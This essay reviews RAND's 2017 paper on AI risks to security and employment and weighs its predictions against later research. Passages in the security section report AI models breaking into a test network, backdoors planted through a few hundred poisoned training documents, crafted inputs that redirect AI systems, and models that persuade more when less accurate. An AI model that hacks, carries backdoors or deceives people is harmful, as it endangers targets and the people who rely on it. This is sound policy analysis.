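# RAND's 2017 paper "The Risks of Artificial Intelligence to Security and the Future of Work"

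## What is the RAND paper, and how did it differ from other early AI policy agendas?

*The Risks of Artificial Intelligence to Security and the Future of Work* is a short paper for policymakers about how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect national security, domestic security and employment. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organisation with long ties to the US military, published it in the first week of December 2017. Its authors were Osonde Osoba, a RAND engineer, and William Welser IV, who led RAND's engineering and applied sciences department that year. The paper contains a simple framework for judging which occupations machines could take over and ends with recommendations on four themes.

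RAND itself funded the work through its Center for Global Risk and Security, using gifts from supporters and income from its own operations. The authors and their colleagues, rather than a client, therefore chose the topics, which is a reason to look closely at how they did so.

The 2017 paper is what RAND calls a Perspective. Another Perspective, Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, has the series line "Expert insights on a timely policy issue" on its cover. The catalogue Policy Commons lists a newer paper from the same part of RAND's website, by Pokhriyal, Najera and colleagues, under the series name Expert Insights and classes it as commentary. The 2017 paper can also fairly be called commentary, since it offers informed opinion in a short format. RAND publishes its longer studies as research reports, and Osoba and Welser had written one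 earlier in 2017.

### The earlier report on biased algorithms

In *An Intelligence in Our Image*, Osoba and Welser (2017) aimed to explain the danger of relying on algorithms uncritically, especially when a program affects whether someone gets credit, housing or a job. The report was out by 18 April, when the Arizona radio station KJZZ ran an item about it, Brodie's *Algorithms May Not Lie, But They Can Have Bias* (2017). The same RAND center ran the project, using gifts from its advisory board.

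Osoba and Welser mainly argued that a program can follow the same procedure every time and still be unfair. Programmers tend to check whether their code is correct, but a system that learns can pass that check and still pick up bad behaviour from its data. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that passed extensive testing. Twitter users then fed it material until it made a series of offensive statements. Osoba and Welser called this dependence on training data the "data diet vulnerability", which the December paper treats as a security problem.

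The most original part of the April report is a small simulation of predictive policing. Two groups commit crimes at the same rate, and a "vigilance" setting fixes the chance that the police detect a crime in each group. The software then raises vigilance wherever past records contain more enforcement. As a hypothetical example, if ten in every hundred people in each group break the law, and the police catch four of the ten in one group and two in the other, the records make the first group look twice as criminal. The software directs more attention to that group, the police catch more people there, and the gap in the records grows. In the RAND plot, the two enforcement rates diverge over twenty rounds of updating, although the crime rates stay equal.

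This is a toy model, so it doesn't show how often real police software behaves this way. It does prove that a reasonable-looking rule is enough to produce the effect, with no prejudice in the code. For evidence from a real system, Osoba and Welser relied on ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, the program wrongly gave Black defendants a higher risk score for violent reoffending twice as often as it did white defendants. Osoba and Welser also warned that making an algorithm fairer usually makes it somewhat less accurate, because designers may have to hide or blur information that helps it predict.

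The December paper is about two worries that the April report had already mentioned in passing in its opening pages. One is that automation was reaching mental work such as journalism and radiology. The other is that a faulty algorithm matters far more in a power grid, a defence system or a financial market than in a dating service. The April report gives the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", a sudden fall in the US stock market.

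The December paper also uses the term "artificial agent", but with a somewhat different meaning. In April the term covered both algorithms and AI systems, including simple sorting rules that involved no learning. One example was the rule in SABRE, a flight-booking system sponsored by American Airlines, which put the airline's own flights on the first page even when rivals had cheaper ones. In December an artificial agent is any device or decision aid that relies on "automated, data-driven, or algorithmic learning procedures". This definition is still very broad, covering both robot vacuum cleaners and software that helps judges set bail. The breadth lets the paper discuss many technologies in few pages, but a warning about "artificial agents" in general may hold for only some of them.

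### How the team worked

Osoba and Welser started with a workshop of RAND staff from many disciplines, deliberately not weighting the group towards AI specialists. This was a sensible choice for a paper about effects on society, though it left fewer participants who could say when an imagined use of AI was technically far-fetched.

The workshop participants each described AI in fewer than five words, and from these descriptions the group arrived at a working definition, "autonomous, non-biological learning system". This is narrower than the definition of an artificial agent, so the workshop and the paper covered slightly different sets of machines. For example, a decision aid that scores loan applications for a bank clerk learns from data, but it's hard to call it autonomous when the clerk makes the decision.

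The participants then did an exercise that RAND calls future-casting. The organisers drew a two-by-two grid of possible futures and split the participants into four subgroups, each of which imagined life in one quadrant and asked what part AI played there. Planners use such grids because nobody knows which future will arrive, and a concern that appears in all four deserves attention whichever one does. Four concerns came up in every subgroup: security, employment, decisionmaking and health.

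The authors kept security and employment and dropped decisionmaking and health. Their April report had largely covered decisionmaking, so omitting it lost little. They then reviewed the published literature on the two remaining topics, and for security they added a second small team.

The agreement between the four groups is some evidence, but weaker than it first seems. All four came from one organisation and had just settled on a shared definition of AI in the same workshop. They were also answering a broad question, and it would be surprising if a group at a defence-minded think tank had left security out of any future it imagined. The exercise is a reasonable way to pick topics, but it can't establish that these are the most serious risks.

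### What the paper leaves out

The paper does not give the number of participants, so a reader can't tell whether "every group" means eight people or forty. It also doesn't rank the dangers it describes or assign them probabilities, so it doesn't help a policymaker who can fund only one programme decide which to choose.

Within days, Benjamin Herold, a reporter at the American schools newspaper Education Week, pointed out that the paper was not original research. In *If the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Work is Unclear*, Herold (2017) called it "smart people distilling the ideas of other smart people", though his review was not hostile. He set the security half aside and looked for what schools could use. He found some comfort in the authors' view that teaching would be hard to automate and plenty of reason to worry about other jobs, but little guidance on what to do. He concluded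 that schools should stop betting on particular job skills and teach students how data and algorithms work, so that they trust them less readily. That advice is his own extrapolation, and it draws at least as much on the authors' concern with misplaced trust as on their job framework.

In the security half of the paper, Osoba and Welser say that they leave cybersecurity aside, but they discuss it anyway. Avoiding it would have been difficult, since an attack on a learning system is usually an attack on a computer.

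The paper is more consistent about "transcendence", the idea that machines might outgrow human intelligence. It sets that idea aside and does not discuss people losing control of advanced AI. The dangers it describes come from systems that people misuse, trust too much or fail to plan for.

### Other agendas from 2016 to 2018

The paper was one of many early AI policy agendas. The Executive Office of the President published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* in 2016. AI Now, a research group at New York University, published its second annual report in October 2017. Calo (2017), a law professor, surveyed the whole field of AI policy in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, held an expert forum on AI in July 2017 and published the results in March 2018.

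Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen co-authors released *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018. That June, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz wrote a primer for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in August.

| Agenda | Question | Method | Risks covered | Intended reader |
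|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Office of the President, December 2016 | How will AI change the US economy, and what should government do? | Staff review of economic evidence; public workshops and comments | Job loss, lower wages, inequality, market concentration | The next administration and its successors |
| AI Now, October 2017 | What is AI already doing to society? | Expert workshop and literature review | Labour, bias, rights and liberties, weak governance | Public agencies, companies, researchers |
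| Calo, 2017 | Which policy questions does AI raise? | One scholar's survey of the debate | Injustice, use of force, safety, privacy, lost jobs and tax revenue | Policymakers, investors, scholars, students |
| RAND, December 2017 | What could AI do to security and work? | Internal workshop, then literature review | Security and employment | Policymakers |
| Brundage, Avin and co-authors, February 2018 | How could attackers use AI in the next five years? | Expert workshop and further research | Digital, physical and political attacks | Policymakers and AI researchers |
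| GAO, March 2018 | What are AI's opportunities and challenges? | Expert forum | Problems in cybersecurity, vehicles, criminal justice, finance | Congress |
| CNAS, June 2018 | What must policymakers understand about AI? | Expert primer | Unreliable systems, accidents, misuse | National security officials |
| Dafoe, August 2018 | What research would help the world handle advanced AI? | Research agenda | Arms races, inequality, loss of control | Researchers |

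The RAND paper was unusual in tying AI's effects on security to its effects on work. The White House staff wrote about the economy, while Brundage, Avin and their co-authors wrote about attackers. Calo covered both labour and the use of force, but under separate headings. In a passage that Herold quotes, Osoba and Welser warn that a weak response to AI's economic effects could shut many people out of society and "pose risks to national stability". On this view, unemployment is itself a security problem. This is a good idea that few of their contemporaries discussed at length, but the paper is too short to cover either subject in depth.

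The economic half of the RAND paper is the weakest part when compared with the White House report. Staff from five offices worked on the White House report, after five public workshops and a public call for information. They reported that researchers' estimates of the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two ran from 9 to 47 percent. For scale, they added that shrinking or closing businesses destroy about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other employers add slightly more. Their proposed remedies included wage insurance and stronger unemployment benefits. Osoba and Welser distrusted such forecasts and called the record of past ones "pretty abysmal". The White House (2016) shared some of this doubt. When it announced the report, it named drivers and cashiers as likely to face displacement or a restructuring of their jobs, but conceded that the evidence did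 not allow specific predictions.

Calo was more open than the RAND team about how he chose his topics. He wrote that he included questions that had received sustained attention from academics and policymakers, listed the reports and meetings he had in mind, and called the result idiosyncratic. Readers can check and dispute that list, but people outside RAND can't do the same with its workshop, whose size is unknown.

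He also gave reasons for leaving out AI transcendence, whereas Osoba and Welser only stated that they were leaving it out. He thought AI posed no existential threat in the foreseeable future, because nothing in current research pointed towards a machine with human-level ability across all domains, and he argued that too much attention to the possibility would distract policymakers from present harms. The White House staff also thought it unlikely that machines would broadly match humans within twenty years. Osoba and Welser's choice was therefore not unusual for 2017. Eight months later, Dafoe made the opposite choice and put advanced AI at the centre of his agenda.

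The citations support only a few claims about how these similar documents influenced one another. Calo cites the White House report on the need for a thicker safety net, and he had hosted the first White House workshop on AI policy. Osoba and Welser, in their April report, cite earlier White House warnings about discrimination in automated decisions. Like Calo, they also cite Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 paper on bias in computer systems, ProPublica's work on COMPAS, and Barocas and Selbst on discrimination through big data. These common sources explain much of the overlap between them. Calo last checked his web references in October 2017, and the GAO had held its forum that July, so neither could have drawn on the paper RAND published in December.

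## How did the paper expect AI to threaten security, and what has happened since?

Osoba and Welser sorted the dangers by origin. They classed threats from outside actors, such as foreign governments, as national security, and risks that arise within the state, including unfair treatment by its own courts, as domestic security. Some dangers belong to both categories. A foreign government that tries to manipulate voters, for example, does so through services and quarrels that already exist at home. They also briefly discussed whether software might gain legal personhood, which would let a program own property or sign contracts in its own name. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that rule this out.

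### Cyberattack

The paper's argument about hacking starts from two pieces of malicious software. Mirai, which spread in 2016, took over huge numbers of poorly secured cameras and routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. Each copy was small and simple. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It needed a lot of code to recognise the particular industrial equipment that its makers wanted to sabotage.

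Osoba and Welser concluded that more intelligent malware is larger and therefore easier to detect, so attackers had to limit its intelligence to keep it hidden. The researchers thought distributed AI might remove this limit. Many small programs, each unremarkable alone, could behave intelligently as a group without giving defenders a large program to detect.

AI did become good at hacking, but not in this way. The clearest measurement comes from the British government's AI Security Institute. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April the best result had been on a smaller, weakly defended network, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of the institute's 10 test runs.

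The new network, Zero Energy, imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier test networks, it contained no weak route planted for the models to find. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building it. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

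The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave them more initial access than intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small, used no cloud services and had no human or AI defenders responding to the intrusion. However, the institute thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

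In these attacks, the intelligence is in a large model on somebody's servers rather than in the malware. The model studies the target from a distance and decides what to try next. As Osoba and Welser expected, the size of AI systems no longer protects defenders, but only because the model never has to enter the victim's network. The company that runs the model can cut the attacker off, which is a weakness Stuxnet didn't have. Attackers have ways around that, including models that anyone can download.

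There is much less evidence about stealth, which was the point of the original argument. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, a test with no security team watching can't show whether a model would escape notice. Reports from real attacks suggest that current tools are bad at avoiding detection. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The NCSC describes the activity as noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future tools may do more to hide it.

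The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, made the same point about the year as a whole in a speech previewed in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). He blamed flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find at scale. Even the leading models have mostly used simple methods outside the laboratory. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

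The 2017 paper was right that AI would free attackers from an old constraint, but wrong about which one. The first limit AI has removed is the cost of skilled labour. A human attacker gets tired and has to choose targets, while a $168 AI run can continue through the night and start again elsewhere.

### Corrupted training data

Osoba and Welser treated the data diet vulnerability mostly as a source of unfairness in their April report, but in December they presented it as something an enemy could use. A learning system has no independent way to tell a false record from a true one, so anyone who can alter its training data can alter the system without breaking into it.

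Their example was a surveillance system that searches for signs of a threat. If enemies know what data the system learns from, they can plant misleading data there and teach it to treat their activity as normal. The system's owners still trust it and stop looking where it reports nothing. The authors called such a system an "unwitting automated double agent".

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples to attack a large language model as a small one. This contradicted the common view that large systems learn from too much data for poisoning to work. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make poisoning harder as models grew. The research team came mainly from the AI Security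 Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They mixed a small number of documents into the training text to teach the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. The models responded to the phrase by producing gibberish, which was harmless and easy to measure.

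The attack worked with about 250 documents at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. At 0.1 percent, a figure from earlier work, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

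Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted examples also mattered far more than their share of the total in fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. In this case, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

This closely fits the double agent idea. A backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so its owners can test it thoroughly and find nothing wrong. But the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, while a real attacker would have to get them past any filtering the company does. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones, and a related backdoor slowly weakened in some models as the team kept training them on clean text. Nobody in the study attacked a surveillance system, so the 2017 scenario is still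 hypothetical, though more plausible than it was then.

An attacker may not need the training data. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that people can write inputs that make a trained AI system produce results of their choosing. This matters more now that such systems process web pages and emails. Osoba and Welser's dietary metaphor still applies, but it has to cover the inputs a system receives in use as well as its training data.

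### Manipulation

Osoba and Welser began their account of manipulation with the filter bubble, in which online services learn what each person likes and show more of it, so people may gradually see a narrower range of views. A manipulator can then send each group a message that fits its existing beliefs. They added a less familiar step, in which an artificial agent could find like-minded groups that don't know about each other and connect them, turning scattered discontent into a movement. A hostile government could use this to divide a country without inventing new grievances.

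"The Risks of Artificial Intelligence to Security and the Future of Work" reported no sign that anyone had deliberately used AI for online manipulation in 2016, although that year's American election had made such manipulation a major political subject.

The largest test of AI persuasion so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. They ran three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, who discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The team measured how far participants' opinions moved and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

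The models changed people's minds, and a conversation worked better than a written message. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect the most, by as much as 51 percent, followed by instructions on how to argue, which raised it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point on average. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

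This fits poorly with the 2017 paper's account, in which the danger came from knowing the target. On Hackenburg's evidence, a propagandist gains more from a model that writes at length and is unreliable on facts than from a detailed profile of each voter. An important limit of the experiments is that the participants had agreed to take part and were paid, while in ordinary life a propagandist must first get someone's attention. Personal data may still help with that, even if it does little to make the argument itself more persuasive.

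Later evidence only partly supports the idea of the filter bubble. In *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to study users during the 2020 American election. The typical user got about half of the content in their feed from like-minded friends, pages and groups, a large share but far from all of it. For three months the researchers cut this material by about a third for more than 23,000 consenting users. These users saw more from other sources, but their political attitudes, hostility to the other party and belief in false claims didn't measurably change.

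Three months is a short time to undo opinions that people have held for years, so the experiment can't show that feeds had no part in forming them. It also measured averages, which could miss the effect of the agent that links isolated groups, because that agent would work on a small minority. The most telling evidence on that point comes from a 2016 internal Facebook presentation, which the Wall Street Journal revealed in 2020. In it, a company researcher reported that 64 percent of people who joined extremist groups did so because of Facebook's recommendation tools.

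If that figure is right, software was already connecting like-minded people at the fringes in 2016, the year Osoba and Welser had in mind. The tools were meant to get people to join groups, and nobody had set out to build a movement. Osoba and Welser were looking for deliberate use, so their caution about that year was justified, but the mechanism they described didn't need anyone to intend it.

### Surveillance and biased justice

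The domestic half of the argument is that a state's own AI systems may harm its citizens. A judge may see software's output as a neutral estimate of risk even if the software learned from records of uneven policing, as it did in the April report's simulation. The authors' main example was COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending that their April report had also discussed. In December they wrote that its use had led to significant inequities in sentencing.

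That claim goes back to *Machine Bias* (2016), in which ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the reporters had used the wrong test. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant with a given score is to reoffend, and that likelihood was roughly the same for both groups. Of the defendants COMPAS had flagged as medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants went on to reoffend, so by this measure the score was not biased against Black defendants.

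Both sides had their arithmetic right. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, explained how this was possible in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using a formula that follows from the definitions of the terms:

false positive rate = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags. The letter p stands for the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags.

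Suppose a score works equally well for two groups of 1,000 people each, with a PPV and TPR of 0.6 in both, but half of the first group reoffend and only 30 percent of the second. The numbers are then as follows.

| | First group (p = 0.5) | Second group (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60 percent) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged, if 60 percent of them reoffend | 500 | 300 |
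| Flagged by mistake | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40 percent | about 17 percent |

A person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a bad score in the first group as in the second. Both groups are treated the same way and a flag means the same thing in each, so the gap comes entirely from the difference in p.

A designer can close the gap only by giving up something else. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 17 percent, without changing the chance that a flagged person reoffends, would mean catching only about 26 percent of that group's reoffenders instead of 60 percent. If the score still caught 60 percent, a flag would have to mean a 78 percent chance of reoffending in the first group and 60 percent in the second. The score can't be equal across the groups on all three measures unless they reoffend at the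 same rate or it produces no false positives.

"Biased" therefore covers at least two complaints. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble cares about the false positive rate, while a judge cares about what the score means. Better statistics can't settle which standard to use, because the choice depends on which mistakes matter most. By ProPublica's count, about 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants in Broward County reoffended, so some conflict between the two standards was unavoidable.

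This doesn't clear COMPAS. The formula takes p as given, but researchers observe arrests and charges rather than crimes. If the police watch one group more closely, that group's recorded p rises even when its behaviour is the same. A score can then pass Northpointe's test and still carry the effects of unequal policing into the courtroom.

The paper's claim about sentencing went further than this evidence. ProPublica compared scores with later offences and did not measure whether the scores had changed anyone's sentence. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Courts elsewhere did use COMPAS at sentencing, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed this in 2016, provided the score did not decide the outcome. But showing an inequity in sentences would require comparing the sentences judges gave with and without a score.

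Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac later made that kind of comparison for a different tool in Virginia. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, they found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. The harm Osoba and Welser described is therefore credible, because scores can change sentences. In 2017, though, Osoba and Welser could properly have claimed only that COMPAS made unequal errors. Chouldechova's article had appeared about six months before their paper, and mentioning it would have made their example more accurate.

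## Which jobs did the paper expect AI to take over, and was it right?

When Osoba and Welser wrote their 2017 paper, the two best-known estimates of how many jobs machines could take were far apart. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, economists writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, replied in 2016 that only 9 percent of jobs in 21 member countries were at high risk. They also estimated 9 percent for the United States alone, so the choice of countries doesn't explain the gap.

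### Counting occupations and counting tasks

Frey and Osborne thought the usual division of work into routine and non-routine tasks was no longer enough, because computers were moving into non-routine work such as truck driving and medical diagnosis. They looked at how much each occupation depends on creativity, social intelligence, and perception and manual skill. They then gave each occupation a single probability of automation and counted everyone in an occupation above 70 percent as high risk.

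Arntz and her colleagues objected that people with the same job title do different things, so they used a survey of individual workers to score each one's mix of tasks.

In a hypothetical group of 100 bookkeepers, 15 spend nearly the whole day entering invoices, while the other 85 also chase late payers, explain the accounts to the owner and sort out errors that no procedure covers. Frey and Osborne's method gives bookkeeping a high score, so it counts all 100 as at high risk of automation, whereas the OECD method counts only the 15.

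Neither method predicts that anyone will lose a job. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* quotes the economist James Bessen on bank tellers. Cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch from about 21 to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and needed more tellers overall.

Osoba and Welser thought the task-based approach was more detailed and perhaps more accurate. Oddly, they then built a framework that judges whole occupations.

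### What automation had already changed

The paper first described job polarization, a pattern economists had already noticed. In recent recessions, routine middle-skill jobs, such as factory production, had shrunk more and recovered more slowly than other jobs. Low-skill work such as cleaning and high-skill work such as software engineering had held up better.

Another effect is deskilling. Once a machine can do something, employers pay less for the skill and fewer people learn it. Osoba and Welser weren't sure how much this mattered, since the division of labour had deskilled workers long before AI. They also worried that only a few companies had the data, money and technical staff to build AI, and that those companies would therefore collect most of the gains.

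### The chaos and response-time framework

Osoba and Welser distrusted job forecasts and cited some famous ones that had failed. Elizabeth I refused to patent a knitting machine because she feared for her subjects' jobs, but England later industrialised and needed so many workers that it employed children. Around 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers could not realistically drive cars. By 2017 Google, Tesla and Uber were working on self-driving cars.

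Osoba and Welser's verdict of "pretty abysmal" may be too harsh. Epoch AI reports in *Challenges in Predicting AI Automation* that later changes in hiring and wages have partly confirmed several methods of predicting automation by software and robots. In 1966 Paul Armer, also at RAND, correctly predicted that people would spend longer in education and would have to retrain throughout their careers, though he did not try to name the jobs that would disappear.

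One reason for bad forecasts is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. People assume that tasks that take a lot of human concentration, such as chess and mathematical proofs, are hard for a computer. They underestimate tasks that feel easy, such as recognising objects, dealing with other people or picking things up, which are often much harder to program.

Osoba and Welser proposed two factors for judging whether AI could take over an occupation, drawing on earlier RAND research into how people handle surprises at work. The first is chaos, which covers how many different situations a worker must learn to handle, how often the worker has to switch between them, how complex they are, and how wide a range of skills they need. Firefighting, surgery and politics are high in chaos. The second is response time, or how quickly the worker must typically act, from seconds to weeks.

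The reasoning comes from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out what to do next and when to change tasks. The authors thought slow progress in this branch helped explain why AI coped badly with chaotic surroundings. A program has few decisions to make in a job with few tasks and little switching between them, but the number of possible orders grows quickly as tasks are added. Three tasks can be done in 6 different orders, and ten tasks in more than 3.6 million. A short deadline also leaves the program less time to find a good order.

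The authors illustrated the framework with a two-by-two grid containing one example occupation in each cell:

- **Accountant (low chaos, long response time).** This is the easiest kind of job to automate, because the tasks are predictable and there is time to plan.
- **Assembler (low chaos, short response time).** The pace is hard on a human body, but the tasks are few. Car factories have used robots with fixed programs for such work since the late 1950s.
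- **Legal professional (high chaos, long response time).** There is time to think, but the work often depends on social and cultural norms that nobody writes down. The authors doubted that even a much cleverer system would manage this.
- **Teacher (high chaos, short response time).** This is the hardest kind to automate, because many different things happen in no fixed order and the teacher has to react at once.

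The paper's boldest prediction was that AI would take over accountants' jobs. Automation had so far affected factory workers more than well-educated office workers, and Osoba and Welser expected AI to change that.

### Weaknesses in the logic

Chaos combines at least four variables, and the authors don't say how to weigh them. A call-centre worker switches constantly between simple requests, while a surgeon may spend a whole day on one difficult operation, and it isn't obvious which job has more chaos. Neither factor has a scale, and the authors used no data to place their examples, so two careful readers could put the same job in different cells. A software developer has days to finish most tasks, but the work could count as low in chaos because it follows strict rules, or as high because every bug is different.

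In the framework, response time means the deadline for responding, which is also easy to confuse with the length of the task. A lawyer may have a week to answer a letter that takes an hour to write, while a teacher giving an hour-long lesson has seconds to respond when two pupils start fighting. It's doubtful that short deadlines are generally bad for machines, because computers react much faster than people, which is why people use them to trade shares. A tight deadline protects a human worker only if the machine needs longer than that to work out what to do.

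The grid also doesn't account for physical work. This is surprising, because the paper had just explained Moravec's paradox, which implies that a job needing skilled hands may be hard to automate however orderly it is. The grid leaves out how easy it is to judge whether the work is good, too, although the paper had noted that AI does best when this is easy.

### How the four examples turned out

The best recent evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), which sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much a large language model could speed up their tasks. It used existing ratings, which score a task 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if doing so would require extra software, and 0 otherwise.

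| Occupation | Framework's order (1 = most automatable) | Exposure group (5 = most exposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 1 | 5 |
| Assembler | 2 | 1 or 2, depending on the type |
| Legal professional | 3 | 4 for lawyers, 5 for paralegals |
| Teacher | 4 | 3 for elementary, middle and secondary schools |

Osoba and Welser were right about accountants and right that teachers would be less exposed than lawyers, but they greatly overestimated how exposed assemblers would be. In their defence, the ratings cover only language models, and ordinary factory robots can do plenty of assembly work. But they offered the framework as a way to find the next opportunities for AI, which turned out to be in offices.

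Response time predicted exposure to AI better than chaos did for these four jobs. Accountants and lawyers have long deadlines, and as the paper's reasoning implies, accountants are more exposed than assemblers and lawyers more than teachers. Chaos gets one comparison backwards, because assembly work is orderly but less exposed than teaching. Four jobs prove very little, though, and a simpler explanation is that accountants and lawyers work mainly with documents, which language models handle well.

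The ratings show what AI could do, not what people use it for. In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic tried to measure actual use of its Claude models. It counted tasks that a language model could speed up and that people were already giving to Claude at work. A task got full weight if Claude did it alone and half weight if Claude helped a person. By this measure, Claude covered 33 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, although a language model could theoretically speed up 94 percent.

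The Anthropic researchers also point out that AI can grade homework but can't manage a classroom or represent clients in court. These examples fit the 2017 framework fairly well. Grading is fairly predictable and usually not urgent, while managing a classroom is unpredictable and requires immediate responses. The framework suits tasks better than occupations, since most occupations include tasks from several cells of the grid.

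### What has happened to employment

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other businesses, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers found no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it still grew by about 4 percent.

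Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations, while it rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there are now 89 instead of the 110 there would be if they had kept pace, a shortfall of 19 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The gap came from hiring rather than from firms dismissing young people. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in other jobs, so those who lost out were mostly people who were never hired.

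Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. By then they had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position, but they kept falling for more than three years, so the end of the boom can explain only part of the pattern. Rising interest rates don't explain it either, since adjusting for them hardly changes the result.

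Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap shrank to about 9 points. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. It isn't possible to tell from these data which explanation is right.

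The size of the effect in the whole economy is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data but about 2 points in a large government survey, where it could easily have been zero. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration.

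Anthropic's researchers found an even smaller effect. The gap in unemployment between the most exposed quarter of workers and those whose jobs had no measured exposure had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate they could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. They did find that young workers were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14 percent less often than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant.

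The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Many people looking for their first job have no previous occupation, so they aren't recorded in the survey as unemployed accountants or programmers. Hiring in exposed occupations can therefore fall with almost no change in their unemployment figures.

### Software developers and the age gap

Software engineering was the paper's example of high-skill work that had come through recessions well. Osoba and Welser were describing the past, but the example has aged badly. Software developers are now in the group most exposed to AI, and Anthropic found that Claude covered 75 percent of the work of computer programmers, the highest share of any occupation. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors name software development among the occupations where employment of young workers has declined substantially. Their overall result for young workers is almost the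 same when they leave out all computer occupations, so the decline isn't only a slump in the technology industry.
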